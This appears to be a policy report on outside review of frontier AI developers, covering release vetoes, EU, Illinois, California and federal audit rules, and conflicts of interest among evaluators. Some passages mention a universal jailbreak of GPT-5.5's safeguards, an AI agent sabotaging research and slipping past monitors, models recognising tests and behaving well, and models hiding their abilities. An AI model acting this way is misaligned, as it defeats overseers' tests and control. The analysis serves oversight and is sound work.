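Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from management. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes its original form as five trustees, insulated from any financial interest in the company, who would elect a majority of the board within four years. Besides its powers over external reviews, the Trust can block a risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks, since both the board and the Trust must then approve the report.

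The Trust still helps govern Anthropic, and its job is to weigh evidence that others produce, so a reviewer with no vote could influence a decision by convincing the trustees. But after executives approve a report, the policy requires them to send the board and the Trust internal feedback and doesn't require them to send external feedback. Requiring Anthropic to pass on reviewers' comments unedited would be a very small burden.

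### Who judged GPT-5.5?

The lack of any outside power over releases drew public complaint in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute had found it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards that made the model refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users but allowed more help for users OpenAI had vetted.

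The institute also tested these safeguards, and in six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past them in general. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside red teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute could not test that version properly.

Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. He accepted that the new safeguards might work and that OpenAI's monitoring of users gave extra protection, and he did not claim that the model was dangerous. He wrote that all the frontier developers, which would include Google DeepMind, make the final decision on their own releases, and that none of them should.

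The institute is a government body, but a private tester would have been in the same position. Neither would have needed a veto to find out whether the final safeguards worked. Since the first jailbreak took six hours, a delay of a week or two would probably have allowed a serious attempt at another. A failed attempt would have been better evidence for the safeguards than OpenAI's own assurance, though not proof that they worked. A right to a written reply would have added less, because OpenAI had in effect already replied by saying it had fixed the fault.

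### When does stopping a model pay?

Whether a reviewer should be able to stop a release, rather than only delay it, depends partly on how often the reviewer is wrong. Suppose 5% of models are unsafe, and a reviewer flags 80% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the reviewer would flag 40 of the 50 unsafe ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, would be unsafe. Most flags would be false alarms, even though the reviewer is fairly accurate, because safe models are much more common.

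Let *H* be the harm that an unsafe model would do if released, and *D* the total loss from stopping a model, including the loss to its users. Stopping a flagged model prevents 0.296*H* of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when *H* is more than about 3.4*D*.

A developer that bears a tenth of the harm from a release and the full cost of stopping it compares 0.0296*H* with *D*, so it stops the release only if *H* is above about 34*D*. A reviewer who is blamed for all the harm but feels only a tenth of the cost compares 0.296*H* with 0.1*D*, and stops the release if *H* is above about 0.34*D*.

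| Harm from an unsafe model | Better choice for a flagged model | Developer's choice | Choice of a reviewer with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.34*D* | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.34*D* to 3.4*D* | Release | Release | Stop |
| 3.4*D* to 34*D* | Stop | Release | Stop |
| Above 34*D* | Stop | Stop | Stop |

A veto over flagged models helps only when the harm from releasing an unsafe model (*H*) is between 3.4 and 34 times the loss from stopping a model (*D*). If *H* is 10*D*, the developer would release all 135 flagged models without a veto, and the 40 unsafe ones would do 400*D* of harm. Stopping all 135 loses 135*D*, so the veto produces a net gain of 265*D*. If *H* equals *D*, the reviewer stops the same 135 models and loses 135*D* to avert 40*D* of harm, a net loss of 95*D*.

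A very cautious reviewer might also block models that passed the tests. Of the 865 unflagged models, 10 are unsafe, so stopping one of them is worthwhile only if *H* is above about 87*D*. A reviewer who feels only a tenth of *D* would stop it if *H* is above about 8.7*D*. If *H* is between those two values, the reviewer would veto every model, regardless of the test results.

Supporters of a veto can reply that the harms they worry about are far larger than 3.4*D*. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could do thousands of times more damage than a few months' delay. The table shows a developer stopping such a model without a veto, but it assumes that the developer always bears a tenth of the harm. In fact, no company can lose more than it owns. Suppose a delay would cost a company its lead over its rivals, and the most it could lose in a disaster is three times that cost. Its expected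 loss from releasing a flagged model is then about 0.9*D*, which is less than the cost of stopping, so it releases the model however large *H* is.

Opponents can argue that competition reduces the benefit of stopping a release. If rivals' models would cause half of the harm anyway, stopping one model averts only the other half, and the threshold for stopping rises to about 6.8*D*. If rivals' models would cause nine-tenths of the harm, the threshold rises to 34*D*. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not binding itself alone. This is a good argument against giving a reviewer a veto over a single developer, but a much weaker one against a veto that applies to all developers.

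On these numbers, a delay is better than an immediate veto when a second test is possible. Suppose another reviewer, equally accurate and with independent errors, tests the 135 flagged models. This reviewer flags 32 of the 40 unsafe models and 9 or 10 of the 95 safe ones. A model flagged twice has about a 77% chance of being unsafe, so stopping it is worthwhile once *H* is above about 1.3*D*. The second test clears about 85 safe models that a veto would have blocked, but also 8 unsafe ones. The second test is much less useful if both reviewers make the same mistake, for instance because the model recognises both sets of tests.

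Real reviewers may also be less cautious than the one in the example. METR needs good relations with the companies to do its work, and a reviewer who expects to lose access after an unpopular refusal to approve a release may behave more like the developer.

### Legitimacy, liability and appeal

A veto would let a small private organisation decide whether millions of people can use a product. METR and Apollo Research are unelected, but so are OpenAI's executives, and the people an unsafe model might harm have no say in its release. A private veto is easier to defend if a public body sets the standard in advance and the reviewer only decides whether a model meets it. The reviewer could then refuse a model because a jailbreak works, but not because it believes AI in general is moving too fast.

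Liability could change the developer's decision without giving anyone a veto. If the developer in the example bore half of the harm instead of a tenth, it would stop flagged models whose potential harm exceeded about 6.8*D*, rather than 34*D*. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a company is least able to pay for the largest harms.

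Liability and vetoes can also interfere with each other. A developer that is sued might argue in its defense that an independent reviewer had approved its model. If people could sue the reviewer for approving an unsafe model but not for blocking a safe one, it would have the same reason to be overcautious as the reviewer in the example.

When 95 of every 135 flags are false alarms, the developer needs a way to appeal a veto. The developer should not choose who hears the appeal, because it could keep asking until somebody agreed. A panel chosen by neither side could order a second test and decide within a fixed time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for dispute resolution and cooling-off periods, but these govern the assessments. If a reviewer has no vote on a release, the developer has no decision to appeal.

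Reviews are also slow. METR spent two months on one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Delaying a release can reduce safety. OpenAI released Astra to businesses first so that they could use it to deal with their vulnerabilities, and blocking it entirely would have denied them that help. False alarms would do less damage if a reviewer could limit a launch to vetted customers instead of only allowing or forbidding it.

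A veto that a developer grants voluntarily may not last. An Anthropic employee notes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company has always been able to revise its policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Under the current version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A company that can revise its own policy could remove a reviewer's veto just when the reviewer wanted to use it, unless a contract or a law prevented this.

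### Models that are not up for release

A veto over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a safety test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another problem that arose before release, when a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, then restored limited access. A reviewer with power only over the release would have had no say in the decisions to pause and restore access.

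A release veto might increase the risks from a developer's internal use of a model. A developer that expected a refusal could decide not to seek approval and use the model in-house to speed up its research. The company's staff and systems would keep using the model, but fewer outsiders would see it.

OpenAI already varies its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once customers have the model. In September 2026, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An outside reviewer could judge that documentation, which would move the review months earlier.

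Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The company can keep using the model in the meantime.

A power to pause would suit a training run better than a power to approve or reject it, because a run has no launch date and a reviewer could not approve every checkpoint. If the monitors were failing, for example, the reviewer could require a halt of a few days while the developer investigated, and the developer would then decide whether to resume. A false alarm would delay the company's research somewhat, but no customer would lose a product.

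## What role does the law give outside reviewers?

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States requires the developers of the most capable AI models to let an outsider check their work. Illinois will be the first state to require it, from 2028. California has written rules for AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. In the European Union, regulators can already appoint experts to examine a model, and a code of practice commits the developers who sign it to using outside evaluators. Some laws have reviewers check only whether a company followed its own safety plan, while others let them judge whether the plan is good enough.

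### The European Union

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them and try to break their safeguards, but developers can use their own staff for all of this.

Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, conduct its own evaluation of a model. It can do this when the developer's information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. They must have technical expertise and be independent of every AI developer, not only the one under examination. The Commission can demand access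 to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses.

If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. But it does not have to evaluate any particular model, and developers can release a model without waiting for an evaluation.

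The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes outside review more routine. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to their own tests. They can go without outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment, or if they searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

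Both exceptions could cover many models. The first relies on the developer's initial judgement that its new model is as safe as the old one, although outside tests might have shown otherwise. The second depends on how many evaluators are available, and a developer that needs an answer in three weeks may honestly find that they are all busy. The developer must justify using an exception in its report to the AI Office, so the regulator can at least question its reasons.

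### Illinois

Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in the summer of 2026. The Act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also sets detailed rules for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and for publication of the report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer chooses the auditor, but certain financial ties disqualify a candidate (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

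The audit is fairly narrow in scope. Every large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and manages their internal use. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check of compliance with the Act's framework requirements. An auditor could therefore find that a company kept the commitments in its framework without assessing whether they were strong enough.

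A developer could also weaken its framework to make the audit easier to pass. This would be somewhat embarrassing, because the Act requires the developer to publish any material change, and its reasons for the change, within 30 days. An auditor or journalist could then compare the two versions.

Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that only the state attorney general can enforce the Act and that penalties can reach $3 million per violation. That is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A company might worry more about a published finding that it had broken its own safety rules, because customers, investors and courts could read it.

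An annual audit will usually come too late to affect a particular release, but it could find that a company repeatedly approved models before its safety team had finished testing them. That pattern would be harder to see in a review of one release.

### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must show their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

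The law does not require any developer to use these organisations, and it rules out making an audit a condition of developing or deploying a model (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an approved standard is relevant but not conclusive. This gives cautious developers a modest reason to commission an audit, but much less reason to developers that expect a bad result.

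An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish both minimum standards and more demanding "advanced safety" standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators dropped the commission. The final law requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

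The second law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. A registered auditor may not check its own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay does not count as such an interest. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months in a role relevant to the subject of the audit.

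Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier draft would also have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The legislature removed that cooling-off period, so an auditor can start work at the company soon after signing the report if they did not discuss the job during the audit.

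Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, which does not have to publish it. The auditor must state what it could not assess and any serious gaps in its access, so the client, at least, would not mistake a very limited audit for a thorough one. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. Accountants who follow their own profession's standards are exempt from some of these rules, and the state accountancy board would investigate complaints against them.

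Nonprofit reviewers may have to register as well. California's main frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If METR checked whether Anthropic had followed its own framework, that could be an audit of controls "necessary for compliance with state law", even if the review was voluntary. A test of a model's capabilities would be less likely to count as such an audit.

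### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not include the annual independent audit that earlier drafts required. Like California, New York requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious safety incidents. DLA Piper (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as very similar except for Illinois's audit requirement.

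The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than any of them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. A federal under secretary would license private verifiers, and each "very large" developer would have to hire one for continuing assessment. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months.

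Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would assess whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and would see unredacted material, according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Illinois auditors will answer a narrower question. Penalties under the federal bill could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost ten times the Illinois maximum. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

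The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which promotes licensed verifiers and was the official source of California's SB 813, welcomed the bill but thought the government needed more ways to act before a catastrophe was imminent. Under the bill as introduced, if a verifier found a serious weakness that was not yet an emergency, the government would have few ways to make the developer fix it.

CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI has backed the bill's audit requirement but not the whole bill. An earlier draft met more resistance, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to that draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules.

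The bill is far from becoming law. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on third-party audits, which could have blocked Illinois's audits before they began. On 19 November, Trahan's office published a summary of a rewrite that would preserve state laws that are more protective. The full text had not come out by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before its session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

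### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

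The company decides what its controls are meant to do, so an auditor could approve a weak monitor that works as designed. Reports go to the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies did not promise to publish the reports. The Accord also does not set up a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, but the companies said they would meet to develop standards.

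Reuters reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. These dates make inaction easier to notice, but a company can still choose a friendly auditor and a small assignment. No official is responsible for deciding whether an arrangement such as OpenAI's four November agreements is enough.

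Nobody can enforce the Accord directly because it is a voluntary promise with no penalties and no regulator in charge. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission could conceivably enforce it indirectly, since it can act against companies that deceive consumers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the agency is investigating several AI developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices. It might be easy for the agency to pursue a company that advertised an independent audit and never had one, but much harder to pursue a company whose audit was poor.

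Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would profit from a rule that only accredited firms may do the work. It is still a good question, because the signatories can hire anyone they are willing to call independent.

| | Is outside review required? | Who chooses the reviewer? | What must the reviewer see? | What independence is required? | Who receives the report? | What follows a bad finding? | When does it begin? |
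|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Only if the AI Office evaluates a model | The Commission | The model, including source code if requested | Independence from all AI developers | The Commission | Required fixes, restriction or recall; fines | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The developer | Adequate access and information | Independent and qualified | The developer; the AI Office gets available reports | The developer weighs it when judging the risk | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
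| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | Access under rules in the Act | Screening for conflicts of interest | The developer, then the public | Up to $3 million per violation of the Act | 1 January 2028 or later |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants a review | Nothing specified | No control by the developer; no pay tied to results | Nothing specified | No penalty; the audit is relevant in court | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
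| California AB 1405 | No | The developer, from registered auditors | Nothing specified; the auditor reports gaps | No impairing interest, no auditing of own work | The developer | The auditor suggests fixes | 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | – | – | – | – | – | Act takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes for very large developers | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Unredacted material | A federal licence | Depends on the revised text | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders | Not law |
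| White House Accord | Promised, not required | The company | Nothing specified | "Independent", without a definition | A board committee | The committee oversees fixes | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

### Hired, licensed or appointed

The reviewer's authority affects what happens when a company does what it promised, but does it badly. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing every year whether its monitors catch an AI agent that sabotages research. The developer runs the test, but the scenarios are so artificial that the agent probably recognises them as tests and behaves well.

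An auditor hired under the Illinois law could confirm that the test took place and find no violation. She might comment on the scenarios, but the company could ignore her comment. A verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act would have to decide whether the monitoring reduced the risk enough, and could conclude that this test did not show that it had. An expert appointed by the European Commission could write better scenarios and run them on the model. If the agent got past the monitors, the Commission could order the company to improve the monitoring.

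The Commission's expert has the strongest position, partly because the developer is not the client and can't replace the expert. But the expert reviews the company only when the Commission decides to have it reviewed, and may need weeks to learn how its systems work. A hired auditor who returns every year would know the company much better. The independence rule also reduces the number of eligible experts, because many people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a company that makes them.

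Licensing is a compromise because verifiers may still lose clients if they are too strict, but the threat of losing their licence gives them a reason not to be too lenient. That threat works only if the regulator notices lenient reviews and is willing to act on them. Lenient reviews will be difficult to notice, since most models that pass a poor review will not cause a catastrophe, and the regulator will rarely learn which approvals turned out well only by luck. The regulator would probably have to use its own experts to repeat a sample of the verifiers' work.

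None of the three reviewers would decide whether a model goes on sale. In the EU, the Commission could restrict the model, and under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it. The reviewer's evidence would still strongly influence either decision.

### Would mandatory audits become box-ticking?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's witness, Laura Bennett, told legislators that no objective standards existed for judging AI auditors, and that a registry without such standards would produce audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust".

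The Chamber represents businesses that would pay for audits, but the worry is reasonable. Developers who hire auditors because the law requires it want a signed report and may not care whether it is thorough. If no one agrees on how to test whether a model can sabotage its developer's research, auditors will tend to check what they can document, such as whether the right person signed a form. Firms that quickly check paperwork would charge less than firms that rerun experiments, and developers choose which firm to hire. The public might then trust a model more because of an audit that revealed almost nothing about it.

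Supporters have several replies. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for AB 1405, compared AI audits to audited financial statements and said businesses would not work without those statements. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech said small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. Fathom proposes setting a public standard, licensing competing verifiers and letting each improve its methods, instead of writing one method into law.

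Didech is probably right about checking compliance. An accounting firm can establish whether a company ran the tests in its framework and who approved the results. It may be less able to tell whether those tests would detect a model that hides its abilities, and specialists who can are scarce. The comparison with financial statements also has a weakness, because accountants follow detailed common rules that AI auditors do not yet have.

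A checklist audit is still useful if it checks the right things. An auditor who asked only whether every planned test took place would have caught the skipped red-teaming exercise in the earlier example, without needing to understand the model. The law can also raise the standard over time. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from documenting safety procedures to demonstrating that they work.

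Audits seem most likely to become a box-ticking exercise where the company writes the standard, picks the auditor and faces a small penalty, as is nearly the case in Illinois. The main protection there is publishing the audit reports. If the reports list exactly what the auditor tested and what it could not see, outsiders can tell a thorough audit from a thin one, and the attorney general can ask why a company keeps choosing thin ones.

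### Protecting reviewers and the people who talk to them

Many people who test AI systems have no agreement with the developer. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so a researcher who looks for dangerous flaws can lose their account or face a lawsuit. In March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing if they disclose flaws responsibly. Hundreds of people signed an accompanying open letter.

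In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the federal ban on circumventing digital locks. It thought the researchers' difficulties came mostly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed.

The EU's Code of Practice came much closer to what Longpre and colleagues had asked for. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with few safeguards, and not to take legal action over the testing or the published findings. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. Developers may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This gives the evaluators a stronger right to publish than some reviewers inside the companies, such as Anthropic's first-tier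 reviewers, who need the company's approval.

Neither of California's auditor laws offers reviewers a similar safe harbour. AB 1405 forbids auditing firms to silence or punish employees who report the firm's own violations to the authorities. That protection does not cover an auditor's employee who exposes a developer's wrongdoing.

Developers' employees have somewhat more protection. Under SB 53, staff who work on severe risks may report certain dangers and violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. If the company retaliates, they can sue and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting system, update the reporting employee monthly and summarise reports for directors quarterly, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm also says New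 York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to certain recipients, but outside reviewers are not among them. An engineer who told METR that a safety test never happened would therefore have a weaker claim under the law than one who told the attorney general, even if METR was working on site at the company's invitation. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers after contact with outside reviewers made this a practical concern for staff, whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

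It is also unclear whether California's SB 53 protects the reviewer, because it covers employees and an embedded reviewer is employed by someone else. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, is broader and also covers contractors and people working under them. But it mainly protects reports to the company or the authorities, and it protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, so a private conversation with a reviewer may fall outside it too.

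Legislators could close part of the gap by protecting employees who give information to a reviewer the company has admitted. Employees could then answer the reviewer's safety questions without getting permission for each conversation, and the reviewer's confidentiality agreement would still protect trade secrets. Companies might object that this would encourage staff to hand over far more than the reviewer needed. A narrower rule could protect only disclosures about severe risks or broken safety commitments, much as California already does for reports to officials.

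## Who pays the reviewers, and what other ties do they have to developers?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers had done 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The remaining 166 or so average about two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

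The same few foundations, companies and governments appear repeatedly among the evaluators' funders, and funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Suppose, for example, that twelve evaluators each drew three funders at random from a pool of twenty. A typical funder would support about two evaluators, so chance would be a very poor explanation if one funder supported eight.

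A foundation that worries about AI will naturally support several groups that test it, so two evaluators with separate staff may depend on the same donor. Shared funding doesn't show that any funder influenced a result, but it makes agreement between those evaluators somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

The researchers could count only the money that evaluators and funders disclose. If a contract keeps a developer's fee secret, the evaluator looks unpaid. Pooled funds, which combine gifts from many people, also distort the count, because one donor who gives through three funds looks like three donors and a fund with a thousand small donors looks like one. Funding could therefore be more or less concentrated than it appears.

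### Fees, donations and investors

According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations. METR is an exception on payment. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which supervises some of the companies METR reviews.

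In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its public list of supporters does not show how much each gave. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles this to $142 million a year, which is misleading because donors may have committed the money over several years and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

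METR's policy also means that OpenAI should not be paying it for the assessments announced in November. Transluce is a nonprofit too, but nonprofits can charge fees. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, aims to charge its partners at least as much as industry consultants would and puts any profit back into its work, according to its *support us* page. Readers of the reports by Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire therefore need to know whether OpenAI paid for each one, whether or not the reviewer is a nonprofit.

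Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor. The announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the shares or has any control over Goodfire.

Faculty's owner, Accenture, has a wider business partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture itself as an evaluator and says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they review. Accenture is so large that even a generous review fee would matter little to it, but the partnership could matter more. If Accenture earns money by helping clients use Claude, a report that frightens those clients would hurt a separate part of its business. That would give Accenture a reason to prefer a mild report, though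 its reviewers may never feel any pressure to write one.

### Access and free computing

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem (2026)* defines "evaluator capture" as the risk that an evaluator's dependence on developers for revenue erodes the value of its information. By that definition METR is fairly safe, but it still needs things that only developers can provide. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a fundraising post (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*) that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Her examples included METR's free access to models and its policy at the time of accepting donations, within limits, from individual employees of developers. METR has since stopped taking such donations.

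A reviewer who fears losing access is likely to be lenient, mostly in small ways such as those METR admitted to in its assessment of four companies. A commenter on Buck's *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* describes a choice between access and integrity, because a reviewer who speaks out may not be invited back but becomes partly complicit by staying quiet to keep watching.

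Reviewers avoid this dilemma when anyone can download the model. METR marks three of its evaluation reports as having no company involvement, and all three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights. Those developers could not have punished METR for a harsh report by withdrawing access. METR can evaluate the internal models of Anthropic or OpenAI only if those companies grant it access.

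Free computing also encourages leniency, and it may affect which models get tested. METR uses developers' free credits for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so the credits subsidise much of its ordinary work. In March an attacker used up about $600,000 of one developer's credits, which gives some idea of the scale. METR could use some of its donations to buy computing at the normal price instead, but it would still need permission to test an unreleased model.

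### Shares and the donors' shares

A reviewer who owns shares in a developer gains if the developer does well, and so has a reason to reassure the public. Owning shares in a competitor has the opposite effect. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire could create either incentive. As a shareholder, Anthropic benefits if Goodfire pleases OpenAI and wins more work, but as OpenAI's rival it benefits if Goodfire finds something wrong.

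The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations behind the reviewers' open letter, has a standard called AEF-1 that forbids the company under review from controlling the evaluator financially or organisationally. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor, although evaluators must disclose a competitor's equity stake. American heart associations are stricter about their treatment guidelines. Panel members with ties to a company whose drug competes with one in the guideline may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

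Reviewers' donors can also own shares in developers. In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass alleged in a widely read post that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose Anthropic shares help fund the foundations that support it. Protos reported the allegation without checking it. Forbes had found that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, 0.8% would be worth over $7 billion.

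Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and brought no personal benefit. Bass had also linked METR to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on METR's list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds.

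Even if money reaches METR by this route, the incentive is weak. A researcher at METR would have to soften a finding in the hope of protecting a share price, so that a foundation would have more to give away, some of it perhaps to METR. The missing amounts matter because it would be more worrying if METR relied on one such donor for most of its budget. Epoch AI lists its donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, so readers can judge how much it relies on each large donor.

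Bass also suggested that METR's reviews of Anthropic were suspiciously positive. METR usually agreed that the risk was low, but in May it wrote that Anthropic's evidence on automated research did not establish this. A fairer test would be whether METR is gentler with Anthropic than with its rivals. Readers can't test this using the assessment of four companies, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them.

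### Jobs and friendships

Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, whose staff also include former Anthropic employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Few other people know how these companies train and test their models. Despite its new funding, METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and Barnes has complained about the salaries that developers offer.

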